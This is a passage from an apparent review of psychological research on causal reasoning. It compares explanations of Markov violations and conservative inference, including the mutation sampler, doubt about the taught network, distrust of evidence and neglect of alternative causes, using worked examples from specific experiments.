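Both methods produce a Markov violation of 12 or 13 points in the first two rows, about the same as the 12 points Rottman and Hastie found for the common cause network. Both also weaken explaining away. Learning that Z is high should lower the probability of X by 11 points, but lowers it by 5 with pooled visits and by 2 with single runs.

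Only the single runs produce conservative answers. Half of them start with every variable low, and with just three chances to change a variable, more than nine in ten of those never reach a state with X and Z both high, so their answer to the question about Y defaults to 50%. Pooling the visits leaves out these defaults, and the pooled answers are too strong because people imagine the all-high state too often.

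When the common effect is high, single runs also come close to the students' answers, which were nearly the same whether the second cause was low (.69) or high (.70). But the model doesn't explain why the students answered only .59 when the second cause was unknown.

The model also implies that people will treat two independent causes as related when the effect is unknown, because the causes match in both prototype states. With pooled runs of 12, the probability that one cause is high is .55 if the other is high and .44 if it is low, instead of .50 in both cases. Participants made this error in some experiments, though not with Rottman and Hastie's "high" and "low" variables.

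### Fitting the model to people's answers

Davis and Rehder fitted the mutation sampler to 19 experimental conditions with 690 participants and eight networks. They compared it with a standard causal network, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The mutation sampler had the better average score in all 19 conditions and was the better fit for more participants in 16.

They also removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. The full model averaged 5,305, against 5,507 for the standard network (lower is better). The score rose to 5,452 when the imagined states could start anywhere, but only to 5,334 when people could jump to any state instead of changing one variable at a time. The starting states therefore account for most of the improvement for these judgments.

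These fits are better evidence about Markov violations than about weak inference. Davis and Rehder estimated the strength of causal links from each participant's answers, so they could fit weak answers by estimating weak links. This seems to have happened in a common cause experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, where the average estimated strength was .67 under the standard network and .37 under the mutation sampler. The weaker links presumably compensate for the strong answers that pooled visits produce.

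Davis and Rehder also looked for the distortion more directly. They taught 120 students either a common cause or a common effect network and asked them to distribute 50 pennies over its eight states according to how often each state would occur. The students' distributions reflected the familiar errors, implying that two independent causes tend to occur together and that two effects remain related when the cause is known. For the common effect network, the mutation sampler fit the distributions much better than the standard network did (793 against 993, where lower is better). For the common cause network, the standard network fit better (805 against 914).

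The students' answers with the pennies show that the errors aren't limited to questions about conditional probability. But all eight states were printed on the sheet, so the students didn't have to imagine any. They may have believed the states occur in these proportions, whether or not they had formed that belief by sampling.

### Why the model needed a prior

In *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023) examined what the original model implies about individual answers. They simulated 10,000 runs of several lengths for the question P(X | Y, not Z) in the 32-case common cause network. The correct answer is 75%.

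| States in the run | Answers 0% | Answers 50% by default | Answers 100% | Calculated from both kinds of matching state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 93% | 6% | 0% |
| 12 | 9% | 39% | 33% | 18% |
| 48 | 3% | 2% | 22% | 73% |

A run of 12 is close to the average length that Davis and Rehder estimated for causal reasoning. At that length, four in five of the original model's answers are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The model's average answer is conservative, because it can't exceed 71% even if every calculated answer is near 100%. But people rarely answer 0% or 100%, and most of their answers lie between 50% and the correct answer. The model gets the average right by mixing extreme answers with defaults.

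The cause of the extreme answers is that the model treats one imagined case as conclusive. Kolvoort and his co-authors compare this to seeing a tennis ball break a bottle once and concluding that it always will. Their Bayesian mutation sampler adds a prior, which represents what people expect the answer to be before they imagine anything:

answer = (matching states with X high + β) / (all matching states + 2β)

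The number β works like β imaginary observations for each of the two possible answers. In the run of six states above, X was high in both of the states that matched the condition in P(X | Y, not Z). If β is 1, the answer is 3/4, or 75%, instead of 100%. If no state matches, the answer is β/(2β), so the 50% default no longer needs a separate rule. If β is 0, the model is the original mutation sampler.

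This formula has the same form as Enke and Graeber's. With *n* matching states, the answer is a weighted average of the relative frequency and 50%, with a weight of λ = *n*/(*n* + 2β) on the frequency. In this model, λ varies between questions because people imagine fewer matching states when the evidence is unusual, which keeps their answers closer to 50%.

The prior can produce a Markov violation even when the starting states have no effect. Suppose someone imagines exactly the 32 cases in the table and β is 1. With Y and Z high, X is high in 9 of 12 cases, so the estimate is 10/14, or .71. With Y high and Z low, X is high in 3 of 4 cases, so the estimate is 4/6, or .67. The correct answer is .75 both times, but the prior pulls the second estimate further towards .50 because it is based on fewer cases.

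Kolvoort and colleagues fitted both models to the answers of 43 people from the earlier experiment on time pressure. They fixed the causal strengths at the values participants had learned, so neither model could fit weak answers by assuming weaker causal links. They fitted each person's answers separately for every network and deadline, and the Bayesian version did better in 83% of these fits, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Its typical error in predicting average answers was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the original.

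The median β was 1.45 and the median run had about 45 states. In runs that long, the starting states have little influence. On the common cause network with pooled visits, they would produce a Markov violation of only about one point. If the fitted model's violation is larger, much of it must come from the prior and from people with shorter runs.

People with longer estimated runs were more accurate (a correlation of .89), and people with a higher β were more conservative (.75). These correlations are not surprising, because the researchers estimated run length and β from the same answers they used to measure accuracy and conservatism. People with longer runs also took longer to respond, which is a more independent check, although this correlation was weaker (.34).

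The prior is also hard to distinguish from the response bias that Du Charme proposed for urn tasks. A person who expects moderate answers may give the same numbers as one who dislikes reporting extreme ones. Kolvoort and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest changing people's expectations, for example by first giving them training problems with extreme answers, which should make them less conservative if the prior is real.

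### Twenty answers to the same question

If people imagine a new set of cases for each question, the same person should give different answers when asked the same thing twice. Most experiments can't test this because they ask each question only once. Even when a question is repeated, people who recognise it may just repeat their earlier answer.

In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* (2024), Kolvoort, Davis, Rehder and van Maanen disguised the repetition. They taught people common cause networks in five sets of materials, on subjects such as biology and meteorology, with the same probabilities each time. Within each set, they swapped the two effects and asked for the probability that a variable was present or that it was absent, so each participant answered each of six types of question 20 times. They recruited 37 people online and excluded 8 who failed attention checks.

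The remaining 29 participants were inconsistent. Two answers by the same person to the same type of question differed by about 14 points on average when the question gave two variables, and by 11 points when it gave one. This spread differed little between the later sets of materials, so fatigue probably did not cause it. Participants made the usual Markov violations, and most of their answers were conservative.

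The researchers then compared five explanations of why a person's answers vary.

| Model | Why answers vary | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mutation sampler | Each run reaches different states | 17 |
| Motor variability | People reason correctly but respond imprecisely | 8 |
| Parameter uncertainty | People use slightly different strengths and base rates each time | 2 |
| Beta inference | People estimate from a set of cases, which is smaller for rarer evidence | 2 |
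| Encoding error | People misread which variables are present | 0 |

The researchers fitted each model with and without guesses of 50%. For 14 of the 29 people, the best version included guessing. They estimated that people guessed on 14% of questions overall, and more often when reasoning from effect to cause (20%) than from cause to effect (7%). The Bayesian mutation sampler can produce answers of 50% without added guessing, but evidently fewer than people gave.

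Only the Bayesian mutation sampler reproduced Markov violations of about the right size. The beta inference model predicted violations that were too large, and the other models predicted essentially none. This advantage is important because the motor variability model is much simpler and described the rest of the answers nearly as well.

None of the models explained why answers varied less when only one variable was known. A more important problem for explaining weak inference is that even the two best models were not conservative enough. For most types of question, their most common predicted answers were at or above the correct one, while people's most common answers were below it. The fitted Bayesian mutation sampler also averaged about 70 states per run. People may be able to imagine that many before answering, but the model was originally appealing because it needed only about a dozen.

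### Reversing Markov violations

The strongest evidence for the mutation sampler comes from predictions about networks that psychologists had not yet tested. All the networks so far have had generative links, in which a cause makes its effect more likely. An inhibitory link makes the effect less likely, so different states of the network fit the arrows.

Suppose Y raises X but lowers Z. The prototype states then have X and Y high with Z low, or X and Y low with Z high. People who start from these states will too often imagine cases where X and Z are opposites. So when they know that Y is high, they should think X less likely if Z is high too. In 2020, Davis and Rehder predicted a reversal of this kind for a chain with one inhibitory link.

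In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, Rehder and Davis (2021) tested the prediction with 72 undergraduates, using common cause networks. Some learned one generative link and one inhibitory link, for instance that low interest rates cause small trade deficits and prevent high retirement savings. Others learned two generative links or two inhibitory ones.

With two generative links and the cause present, students gave one effect an average probability of 72.5% when the other effect was absent, 85% when it was unknown and 90% when it was present. This is the usual Markov violation. With one generative and one inhibitory link, the violation reversed, as predicted. With two inhibitory links, the two effects should again be positively correlated, and the violation returned to its usual direction but was smaller. Rehder reports finding the same pattern in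 every type of network he tested in his 2024 experiments.

These results rule out a general belief that things which are present tend to occur together, since that belief would produce the same violation for every kind of link. But they don't prove that people start from prototype states, because a prior could also reverse the violation. If Y lowers Z, a high Z is unusual when Y is high, so a person would imagine fewer matching states and stay closer to 50%.

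One reason to prefer the starting states is that the students' answers rose from 85% to 90% when the other effect agreed with the cause. The prior can't explain this rise, because fewer imagined states match a question with two known variables than a question with one. The starting states can explain it. In the 32-case network, pooled runs of four states give .75 for X when Z conflicts with a high Y, .85 when Z is unknown and .87 when Z agrees. Like the students' answers, these estimates drop more for a conflict than they rise for agreement.

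### Making Markov violations disappear

In some networks, no state is consistent with every causal link. Davis and Rehder suggested in 2020 that people would then have no preferred state to start from, so the Markov violations should disappear. Rehder tested this in 2025 with 112 undergraduates and a network of four variables, in which X causes A and B, and A and B each cause Z. If X is known and Z is unknown, A and B are independent, so learning about one should not change the estimated probability of the other.

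Half of the students learned four generative links, so a state in which all four variables are present, or all are absent, fits every link. For the other half, one of the two links into Z was inhibitory, so X makes Z more likely through one route and less likely through the other. No state a person imagines can then fit all four links.

With four generative links, students rated either A or B 9.6 points more likely when the other was present than when it was absent. With an inhibitory link into Z from A or from B, the difference was 2.5 points in each case, which was not significantly different from zero.

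This is harder to explain with a prior that pulls estimates towards 50%. The links from X to A and B were the same in all the networks, so an absent B conflicted with a present X equally in each. A prior should therefore have produced a violation in every network. The remaining 2.5 points could reflect a small effect of this kind, but the prior can't account for the drop from 9.6.

Students might also have found the network with an inhibitory link confusing and paid less attention to all of its arrows. Rehder's estimates give some evidence against this, because in the model without prototype states, the generative links had about the same strength in all three groups (.77, .71 and .73).

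The fits distinguish the models with and without prototype states less clearly than the averages do. In both groups with an inhibitory link, the two models' scores differed by only 0.3 (178.6 with prototype states against 178.3 without in one group, and 186.6 against 186.3 in the other). The version with prototype states achieved a similar fit by using runs about twice as long, which made its starting point nearly irrelevant. Rehder prefers the version without them because it needs no such change. Its runs were about 16 states long, similar to those he estimated for the students who learned only generative links.

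### The costs of the model

The mutation sampler explains several errors with few assumptions, but much of the explanation depends on its assumption about where people start, and no one has observed people's starting states. Davis and Rehder argue that starting from a prototype state is sensible for someone with little time. They tested this on 360,000 randomly generated networks of five variables, using runs of eight states. In about 55% of the networks, starting from a prototype state gave a more accurate picture of the network than starting at random. The advantage was largest in networks with many strong links, but random starts did better in networks with few but strong links.

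The assumption about where people start is also flexible. For judgments about categories, Davis and Rehder estimated from the data how often people start with everything present instead of everything absent. Rehder also mentions the possibility that people are more likely to start from states that break fewer arrows. People would then have preferred starting states even in his 2025 networks, where the prediction of no violation assumed they had none. He expects the difference to be subtle, but a theory that allows both versions is harder to refute.

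Estimates of how many states people imagine also vary widely. The median was about 8 in the 2021 experiment on inhibitory links, while the average was 70 in the experiment with 20 answers per question. Some variation is reasonable, since people may imagine more states when a question seems hard, and the fits made different assumptions about causal strengths and priors. But the number of states is supposed to measure a limit on people's mental resources. Deadlines should tighten that limit, yet they did not reliably lower the numbers that Kolvoort and colleagues estimated.

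The data also don't show which rule people use to move between states. Davis and Rehder tried a different rule, in which people pick a variable and imagine its value again, given the current values of the others. With the same starting states, this rule fitted people's answers about as well but needed longer runs.

The explanation of weak inference is the least supported part of this view. In the original model, average judgments are conservative only because some runs never reach a relevant state and default to 50%, so the model predicts more answers of exactly 50% than people give. The Bayesian version fixes this with a prior centred on 50%, but that prior would make people conservative even if they imagined cases in the correct proportions. The prior is a separate assumption from the starting states, so evidence that Markov violations reverse or disappear supports the assumption about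 starting states but doesn't explain why people's inferences are weak.

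## The view that people answer a different causal model

People may reason correctly from a causal model that differs from the researcher's. A student who suspects that an unlisted cause can also make Y high, for example, should answer .85 where the researcher's network gives 1. If many participants are like this, part of the shortfall comes from scoring their answers against a model they don't hold. Explanations based on doubt, random error and short runs of imagined cases instead assume that the normative prediction is right and that people's departures from it are mistakes.

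There are good reasons to expect people to reason from a different causal model than the one they are given. Outside the laboratory, three variables are never the only ones that matter, measurements can be wrong, and a causal claim that holds in one place may fail in another. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, point out that researchers usually score people as if they were certain about the network, without even allowing for doubt about whether a link's strength is 74% or 75%. People also do better when a problem comes with a causal story that makes sense to them. In a well-known problem about mammograms, people tend to neglect how rare breast cancer is, but Ambuehl and colleagues report that they do so less when the problem gives benign cysts as the cause of false positives.

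People could depart from the experimenter's network by adding links to it, doubting it, distrusting the evidence, or taking "probability" to mean something else. (They could also forget some of the causes, which is a different kind of mistake.) These possibilities lead to different predictions, and only some of them would make people's answers weaker.

### Hidden links between the variables

In 2005 Bob Rehder and Russell Burnett suggested that people assume an underlying common cause that the experimenter never mentioned. If the two effects of Y share a hidden mechanism, one effect carries information about the other even when the state of Y is known. Using one effect to infer the other is then correct, even though it looks like a Markov violation.

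Suppose Y raises X and Z through an enzyme, and half of people have an efficient form of it. In these people, X and Z are each high with probability .90 when Y is high and .10 when Y is low. In everyone else, the probabilities are .60 and .40. The averages across the two groups are .75 and .25, as in the common cause network behind the 32 cases.

Among 200 people with a high Y, 100 with each form of the enzyme, Z is high in 90 + 60 = 150. X is also high in 81 + 36 = 117 of those, or 78%. Z is low in the other 50, and X is high in 9 + 24 = 33 of those, or 66%. Rottman and Hastie's students answered .77 and .65. A stronger hidden mechanism would have given a larger gap and a weaker one a smaller gap, so the close match does not prove that the students assumed such a mechanism, but it shows that a modest one is enough to produce a gap of this size.

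The 32 cases gave the students little reason to abandon such a belief, because they are only about 1.2 times as probable under the experimenter's network as under the one with the enzyme. The instructions did state that no other variables mattered. In experiments with only a verbal description, people have even less information. Rottman and Hastie remark that someone who hears that X causes Y, which causes Z, may not realise that X affects Z only through Y.

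Hidden links explain weak answers much less well. In the example, the probability of X given a high Y is still .75, and so is the probability of Y given a high X. The answer weakens only when someone infers the cause from both effects, because the effects carry some of the same information. The probability of a high Y given two high effects is then .87 instead of .90. The microbe experiment, where people answered .70 instead of .83 from a single feature, needs another explanation.

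Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested the idea in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* (2013). In three experiments, they varied whether the causal relations within a network depended on the same mechanism or on different ones. Marchant and colleagues describe an example from Park and Sloman's work, in which one line joined components A and B of a machine and another joined B and C. The lines were the same colour if the mechanism was the same, and blue and red if it was not. Markov violations were significantly larger when the mechanism was the same, as we would expect if people take the failure of one link as a sign that a similar link may fail too.

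Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015), in *Agents and Causes*, found that violations also depend on which variable people see as the agent, the one that acts. If a transmitter broadcasts to two radios and one radio stays silent, the transmitter may be at fault, so the other radio is probably silent too. If each radio has to search for the signal, one radio's silence gives little reason to expect the other to be silent. Mayrhofer and Waldmann's model ties the assumed sources of error to the agent, and the size of the violations changed as the model predicted when a different variable was the agent.

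A shared mechanism can also explain why violations reverse when Y raises X but lowers Z. If X is low despite a high Y, the mechanism has probably failed, so Y probably has not lowered Z.

Common effect networks are harder for this view to explain. A hidden link between the two causes would reduce explaining away, but it would also make each cause informative about the other when the effect is unknown. The students in Rottman and Hastie's experiments correctly treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, yet they still failed to explain away.

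### Doubts about the network or the strength of its links

A person can get the same answers without believing in an enzyme if they think the links are equally strong in everyone but don't know whether the probability of an effect given its cause is .90 or .60. A high Z is then a sign that the links are strong, and the estimates for X are again .78 and .66. With enough cases, this person would eventually learn how strong the links are, whereas the enzyme would keep varying from person to person.

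This kind of doubt doesn't weaken a simple prediction, because .90 and .60 average to the correct .75. An answer moves towards .50 only if people believe the link is weaker on average than it is. Someone who gives equal weight to the taught link (.75) and to no link (.50) should answer .625.

Some evidence suggests that people do give weight to the possibility that a link is absent. Marchant and colleagues cite evidence that people assume by default that most variables are causally unrelated. They also describe a 2014 study by Björn Meder, Ralf Mayrhofer and Michael Waldmann on inferring causes from effects. Suppose 20 patients have a gene and 20 do not. If a symptom appears in 15 of the first group and 5 of the second, 75% of patients with the symptom have the gene. The same is true if it appears in 3 and 1, but then it's much less clear that the gene matters. Meder and his co-authors found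 that people's judgments depended on the correlation as well as the percentage, much like those of a Bayesian who starts out unsure whether there is a causal link. Experiments in *Inferential Dependencies in Causal Inference* (Carroll, Cheng and Lu, 2012) also support this, favouring models in which people spread their belief over several causal explanations of ambiguous evidence.

Marchant and colleagues turned the idea into a model with one adjustable number. People give some probability to the network they were taught and the rest to a network with no links, in which every variable is high half the time. Their answer is then an average:

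answer = P(taught network | evidence) × its answer + P(no links | evidence) × .50

The weights depend on the evidence in the question, which produces Markov violations. With the best-fitting value, people start out 59% sure of the taught network. In the common cause network, a high Y and a high Z are what the links would produce, so confidence rises to 68% and the estimate for X is .67. A high Y and a low Z fit the links badly, so confidence falls to 42% and the estimate is .60. This drop follows from Bayes' rule, whereas the view that doubt pulls answers to the middle had to assume, without explanation, that λ drops on conflict questions.

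Marchant and colleagues fitted the model to the experiment by Kolvoort and colleagues, who used the same 32 cases and asked 27 types of question about each network. The model's predictions of average answers were typically off by 5.2 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for the taught network alone. The error was about the same (5.3) when they fitted the model to two of the networks and predicted the third. The model did better than the taught network for 40 of the 43 participants, even with the same 59% for everyone. The Bayesian mutation sampler came closer (2.7 points), but its fits used separate parameter values for every person, network and deadline.

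Rottman and Hastie's students were not part of this fit, so their answers are a fair test of the 59%.

| Network | Question | Correct | 59% sure of the network | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X, given Y and Z high | .75 | .67 | .77 |
| Common cause | X, given Y high and Z low | .75 | .60 | .65 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high and Z low | 1.00 | .71 | .69 |
| Common effect | X, given Y high | .71 | .62 | .59 |
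| Common effect | X, given Y and Z high | .60 | .56 | .70 |

The model fits the third and fourth rows well but fits badly when Y and Z are both high. It predicts too little explaining away, but the students' estimates rose when they should have fallen. Marchant and colleagues found the same reversal in the data they fitted and acknowledge that their model does not reproduce it. They also report that the model predicts Markov violations that are too small when the middle variable is present.

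The model explains weak answers, including those based on a single clue. With one high effect, it lowers the probability of a high Y from .75 to .65, and with two, from .90 to .76. But it requires a lot of doubt. The 32 cases are about 4,300 times as probable under the common cause network as under the one with no links. A Bayesian who was only 59% sure of the common cause network after seeing them would have had to start at odds of about 3,000 to 1 against what the experimenter said.

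Marchant and colleagues agree that 59% is low and offer two explanations. People may accept the network in general but wonder whether it applies to the case in front of them, just as wings help most birds fly but not ostriches. Inattention and random answers may also have lowered the estimate. For one-clue questions in the common cause network, their formula is the same as Enke and Graeber's with a λ of .59, so researchers can't use these questions to distinguish participants who rationally doubt the network from those who answer carelessly.

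One argument for the model is that time pressure made people less accurate overall but didn't increase their Markov violations. A shorter deadline should have increased the violations if they came from imagining too few cases, but not necessarily if they came from what people believe about the network.

Rehder's four-variable experiment is evidence against the ideas that people doubt the stated causal links or assume hidden ones. Someone who doubted that X had any effects, or who suspected that its two effects, A and B, shared a mechanism, should have treated A as informative about B in every condition. But the Markov violations nearly disappeared when a link into Z was inhibitory.

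Another way to model doubt is to put a prior on the strengths alone. In 12 of the 16 cases with a high Y, X is high too. A learner who adds one imaginary case with a high X and one with a low X, as a statistician might with so small a sample, estimates the link at 13/18, or .72. If they use this estimate for every question, the answer for two high effects drops from .90 to .87, and the answer for X given a high Y is .72 whatever the state of Z. The prior makes all the answers slightly weaker, but it doesn't explain why people's answers are much weaker when the evidence conflicts.

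Rottman and Hastie's 2016 proposal, beta inference, applies the prior separately to each question. It assumes that people consult only the cases that match the evidence in the question, so the prior has more influence when that evidence is rare. In the common effect network, only four cases have a high Y and a low Z. X is high in all four, but adding one imaginary case with a high X and one with a low X makes the estimate 5/6, or .83. Answering 1 on the basis of just four cases would be rash. The same rule produces a Markov violation, as the prior in the Bayesian mutation sampler does.

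Beta inference explains why some answers are weaker than others, but it does so by ignoring the arrows in the causal network. Someone who trusted the network would know that Z is irrelevant and use all 16 cases with a high Y. Beta inference also gives .58 for X when both Y and Z are high in the common effect network, but the students answered .70.

### Distrust of the evidence

People may accept the network and still doubt what they are told about a particular case. *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism* (Corner, Harris and Hahn, 2010) makes this argument about balls-and-urns tasks. In the classic studies, experimenters said they were drawing chips at random but often weren't; they could tell the chips apart by touch and pick the colour they wanted. Participants could have been a little wary without knowing this, since most everyday sources of information are only partly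 reliable.

Corner and colleagues treat each chip as a report about the chip that a random draw would have produced. Suppose the report is right 60% of the time. In a bag with 70% red chips, the probability of a reported red is .7 × .6 + .3 × .4 = .54. In a bag with 30% red chips, it is .46. A red chip should therefore multiply the odds by 54/46, or 1.17, instead of 7/3. In Grether's regression, a person who reasons this way has a c of .19. This example assumes extreme distrust. A person who suspects that only about one chip in seven was switched would have a c of .70, the average for a single draw.

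The model also gives a slightly lower c for 70/30 bags than for 60/40 bags (.19 against .20). Corner and colleagues present this as a match with Phillips and Edwards, who found more conservatism when the bags differed more. The direction is right, but the effect is far too small. If switches are equally likely for both colours, distrust in this model can make c at most about .05 lower for 80/20 urns than for 60/40 urns, and the difference in Benjamin's review was about .2.

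The effect of distrust on c also depends on what people distrust. If they doubt each chip separately, c stays the same however many chips they see. This agrees with Phillips and Edwards but not with the nine papers in which c fell as samples grew. Corner and colleagues concede that separate doubts are arguably the wrong model when one experimenter draws all the chips, though they argue that participants can't know how the experimenter might be cheating. If people instead see a one-in-five chance that the whole demonstration is rigged and the colours mean nothing, then with 70/30 bags c is .78 after one chip. After eight reds and four blues it is .57, and the answer is .87 instead of .97.

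Corner and colleagues ran no experiment, but they suggest letting participants draw the chips themselves, which had reduced apparent base-rate neglect in a 1988 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and others. If distrust causes conservatism, it should then disappear. In Enke and Graeber's experiment, a computer made the draws and participants were still very conservative. However, they may not trust a program any more than a psychologist.

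On causal networks, distrust of the readings predicts both weak answers and Markov violations. Rottman and Hastie may have encouraged it with their story about broken measuring machines. If readings are wrong one time in ten, a high reading of Y leaves some doubt about Y, so the reading of Z is further evidence about it. In the common cause network, the probability of a high X is then .73 when Z is high, .65 when Z is low and .70 when Z is unknown, instead of .75 in all three cases. The students also answered .65 when Z was low. But they answered .77 when Z was high, and distrust can't push an answer above the correct .75.

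### Different readings of "probability"

Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) used coins in *Explaining away* so that nobody would suspect hidden links. A light bulb turns on if at least one of two coins, tossed in separate rooms, lands heads. With fair coins, learning that the bulb is on should raise the probability of heads on the first coin from 50% to 67%. Then learning that the second coin landed heads should return it to 50%, while learning that it landed tails should raise it to 100%.

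The 197 online participants saw the probabilities and a diagram. Some had fair coins, some had coins that landed heads 20% or 10% of the time, and two groups had a larger network with three coins and two bulbs. Almost everyone understood that the coins were independent. In the four groups, 81% to 100% of participants answered every question about this correctly.

But explaining away was weaker than it should have been. With two fair coins, learning that the other coin had landed heads should have lowered people's estimates by 17 points, but on average it hardly changed them. With the biased coins, the estimates fell by 11 and 14 points when they should have fallen by 26 and 51. A hidden link between the causes can't explain this.

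Many participants kept their initial probabilities, including 76% of those with two fair coins. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that these participants understood the probability of heads as a propensity, a physical system's tendency to produce a certain outcome. A fair coin is still fair after the bulb comes on, so 50% is the right answer if the question is about the coin rather than what we should believe about this toss.

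The answers to the easiest question cast doubt on this reading. When the bulb was on and the second coin had landed tails, the average estimate for the first coin was 77%. With that average, at most 46% of the group can have answered 50%, so the 76% figure must come from the other questions. A good number of people therefore stayed at 50% while the evidence was inconclusive and changed their estimate once the answer was obvious. They seem to have understood that the question was about this toss, but not how to work out the intermediate answers.

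Liefgreen and colleagues think the propensity reading is only part of the explanation. Some participants with biased coins correctly said that the lit bulb made heads more likely, but gave 50% for each coin, or 67% and 33%. The correct answers were 71% and 36%, which add up to more than 100% because both coins can land heads. In *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*, Tešić, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2020) use the term "diagnostic split" for this tendency to divide 100% among the possible causes. Dividing it this way would be correct if exactly one coin had landed heads.

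Tešić (2020) shows in *Explanation and argument* that, when either cause is sure to produce the effect, splitting the probability between the causes is nearly correct if they are rare, and keeping their original probabilities is nearly correct if they are very common. If two coins land heads 90% and 80% of the time, seeing the bulb lit should raise the probabilities of heads slightly, to 92% and 82%. A person who splits in proportion would lower them to 53% and 47%. For this reason, Liefgreen and colleagues proposed tests in which the causes are common.

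A propensity reading explains why people update too little when they reason from effects to causes. Under this reading, answers move toward the base rate, which need not be near 50%. With the biased coins, someone who stays at 20% when the correct answer is 71% is below 50% when they should be above it. The reading doesn't explain Markov violations, because a person who never changes an estimate can't be swayed by an irrelevant variable. It also doesn't explain weak predictions from a cause to its effect, since the propensity is the correct answer there. Rottman and Hastie asked how many of 20 new people would have a high amount of a substance, and a propensity reading of that question is less natural.

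### Can a different model excuse any answer?

One objection to this view is that a researcher who is free to choose the participant's model can make any answer correct. Scientists always rely on auxiliary assumptions, but Gershman (2019) calls an assumption ad hoc when it makes unconfirmed claims designed to accommodate evidence against the theory. In his example, astronomers proposed the planet Neptune to reconcile the orbit of Uranus with Newton's laws, then looked for it and found it.

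The nearest equivalent here is an experiment that changes people's beliefs about the network without changing the correct answers. Park and Sloman's experiments with shared mechanisms and Mayrhofer and Waldmann's with agents do this, but their results concern Markov violations, and no comparable experiment has tested weak answers. Marchant and colleagues use one number for all three networks, which makes their model easy to refute but doesn't show that people have the doubts it describes. Kolvoort and his co-authors note that most explanations of these errors describe the same average answers, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart.

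Some sets of answers, however, fit no causal network. Whatever hidden links or strengths a person has in mind, their beliefs about X, Y and Z have to obey the rules of probability. Everyone with a high Y has either a high or a low Z, so the share of them with a high X must lie between the shares in those two groups. In the common effect network, the students' average estimates of this share were .70 with a high Z, .69 with a low Z, and .59 with Z unknown. No single person could hold these three beliefs under any causal network.

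Averages are less conclusive because some students may have thought X much more likely when Z was high and others when Z was low, while each thought the state of Z less favourable to X was more common. That would be an odd coincidence, but researchers could check for it person by person. A defender could also say that a broken machine makes people doubt the reading of Y, so that "unknown" is itself evidence. This is the sort of rescue that Gershman warns about, unless someone tests it by repeating the experiment with a variable that nobody tried to measure.

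A more direct test is to ask people what they believe about the network and score each answer against their own beliefs. Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards did something like this in their 1968 urn study, and by that standard most of the conservatism disappeared. But the students' beliefs about the larger samples were wrong, even though the correct ones followed from what the experimenters had told them about the urns.

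## The view that people use rules of thumb about causes

Fernbach and Darlow (2009), in *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, scored people's answers against people's own beliefs about everyday causes. They asked 180 people predictive questions, such as how likely a newborn is to be drug-addicted if its mother is, and diagnostic questions, such as how likely the mother is to be addicted if the baby is. They also asked about the beliefs from which these answers should follow: how common addiction is among mothers of newborns, how likely a mother's addiction is to cause her baby's, and how likely a baby is to be addicted when its mother isn't.

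Half of the 40 topics had strong alternative causes. For instance, a baby can also get dark skin from its father. The correct answers in the table come from applying a noisy-OR to people's beliefs. Each person answered only one question per topic, so the table compares some people's answers with other people's beliefs.

| Question | Alternative causes | Correct, given people's beliefs | Average answer |
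|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Weak | 77% | 70% |
| Predictive | Strong | 85% | 75% |
| Diagnostic | Weak | 79% | 82% |
| Diagnostic | Strong | 61% | 59% |

The diagnostic answers were about right, but the predictive ones were too low. The strength of the cause in the question best predicted the predictive answers, and adding the full calculation did not improve the prediction. People seem to have known about the other causes but left them out.

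These predictions did not follow from people's own beliefs, so people were not reasoning correctly with an unusual causal model. This suggests that they know the causal structure but replace part of the calculation with a simpler rule.

### Neglect of alternative causes

*Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* (Fernbach and Rehder, 2013) reports that Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found the same asymmetry in 2010 and 2011, with predictive answers too low and diagnostic ones about right. The neglect also affected gambles. Before the 2010 US elections, people who learned that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were less likely to gamble on the Republicans winning the House of Representatives than people who had no evidence.

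Perhaps people fail to think of other causes. To test this, Fernbach and Rehder taught 96 students about imaginary categories and left a diagram of the causes in front of them. One category was Myastars, a type of star whose high density causes it to have many planets. The students knew how often high density produces many planets (40% or 80%) and how often many planets occur without it (25% or 75%).

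Suppose the figures are 40% and 75%. Out of 100 dense stars, density gives 40 many planets, and other causes do the same for 45 of the remaining 60, so the correct answer is 85%. Someone who ignores the other causes will answer 40%, which is 45 points too low.

The students answered on a slider from "Sure that it doesn't" to "Sure that it does". The last column converts its positions to percentages.

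| Strength of known cause | Strength of alternatives | Correct answer | Answer if alternatives are ignored | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 55% | 40% | About 67% |
| 40% | 75% | 85% | 40% | About 67% |
| 80% | 25% | 85% | 80% | About 87% |
| 80% | 75% | 95% | 80% | About 87% |

The strength of the alternative causes made no difference to the students' predictions, even though the students didn't have to remember anything. Ignoring the alternatives does little harm when the known cause is strong, but the students were just as insensitive to their strength when the known cause was weak, so they weren't saving their effort for the questions where it mattered.

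However, these predictions weren't generally too low. With a weak known cause, students averaged 67%, far above the 40% expected if they had ignored other causes completely. If the slider works like a probability scale, they raised their predictions to account for other causes, but by the same amount whether those causes were weak or strong. The experiment is good evidence that people are insensitive to the strength of alternative causes, but not that this makes their predictions too weak.

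When the students knew that density was low, they did use the information about alternative causes. They judged a large number of planets more likely when those causes were strong (41%) than when they were weak (22%). The 41% is still strange, because the instructions gave the figure as 75%. Fernbach and Rehder suspect that a minority of students took the instructions to mean that low density causes a small number of planets.

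Diagnostic answers also moved in the right direction, from 76% with weak alternatives to 70% with strong ones. If two thirds of the stars are dense, as the researchers assumed, the drop should have been about 14 points instead of 6.

In the second experiment, with another 96 students, the known cause had a strength of 60%. For half the students, the alternative cause was a specific feature, such as a very hot temperature. This made the calculation harder, because a cause that works 75% of the time produces the effect in only 50% of cases if it is present in two thirds of them. The students still ignored the strength of the alternative when making predictions, and now they also ignored it when making diagnoses.

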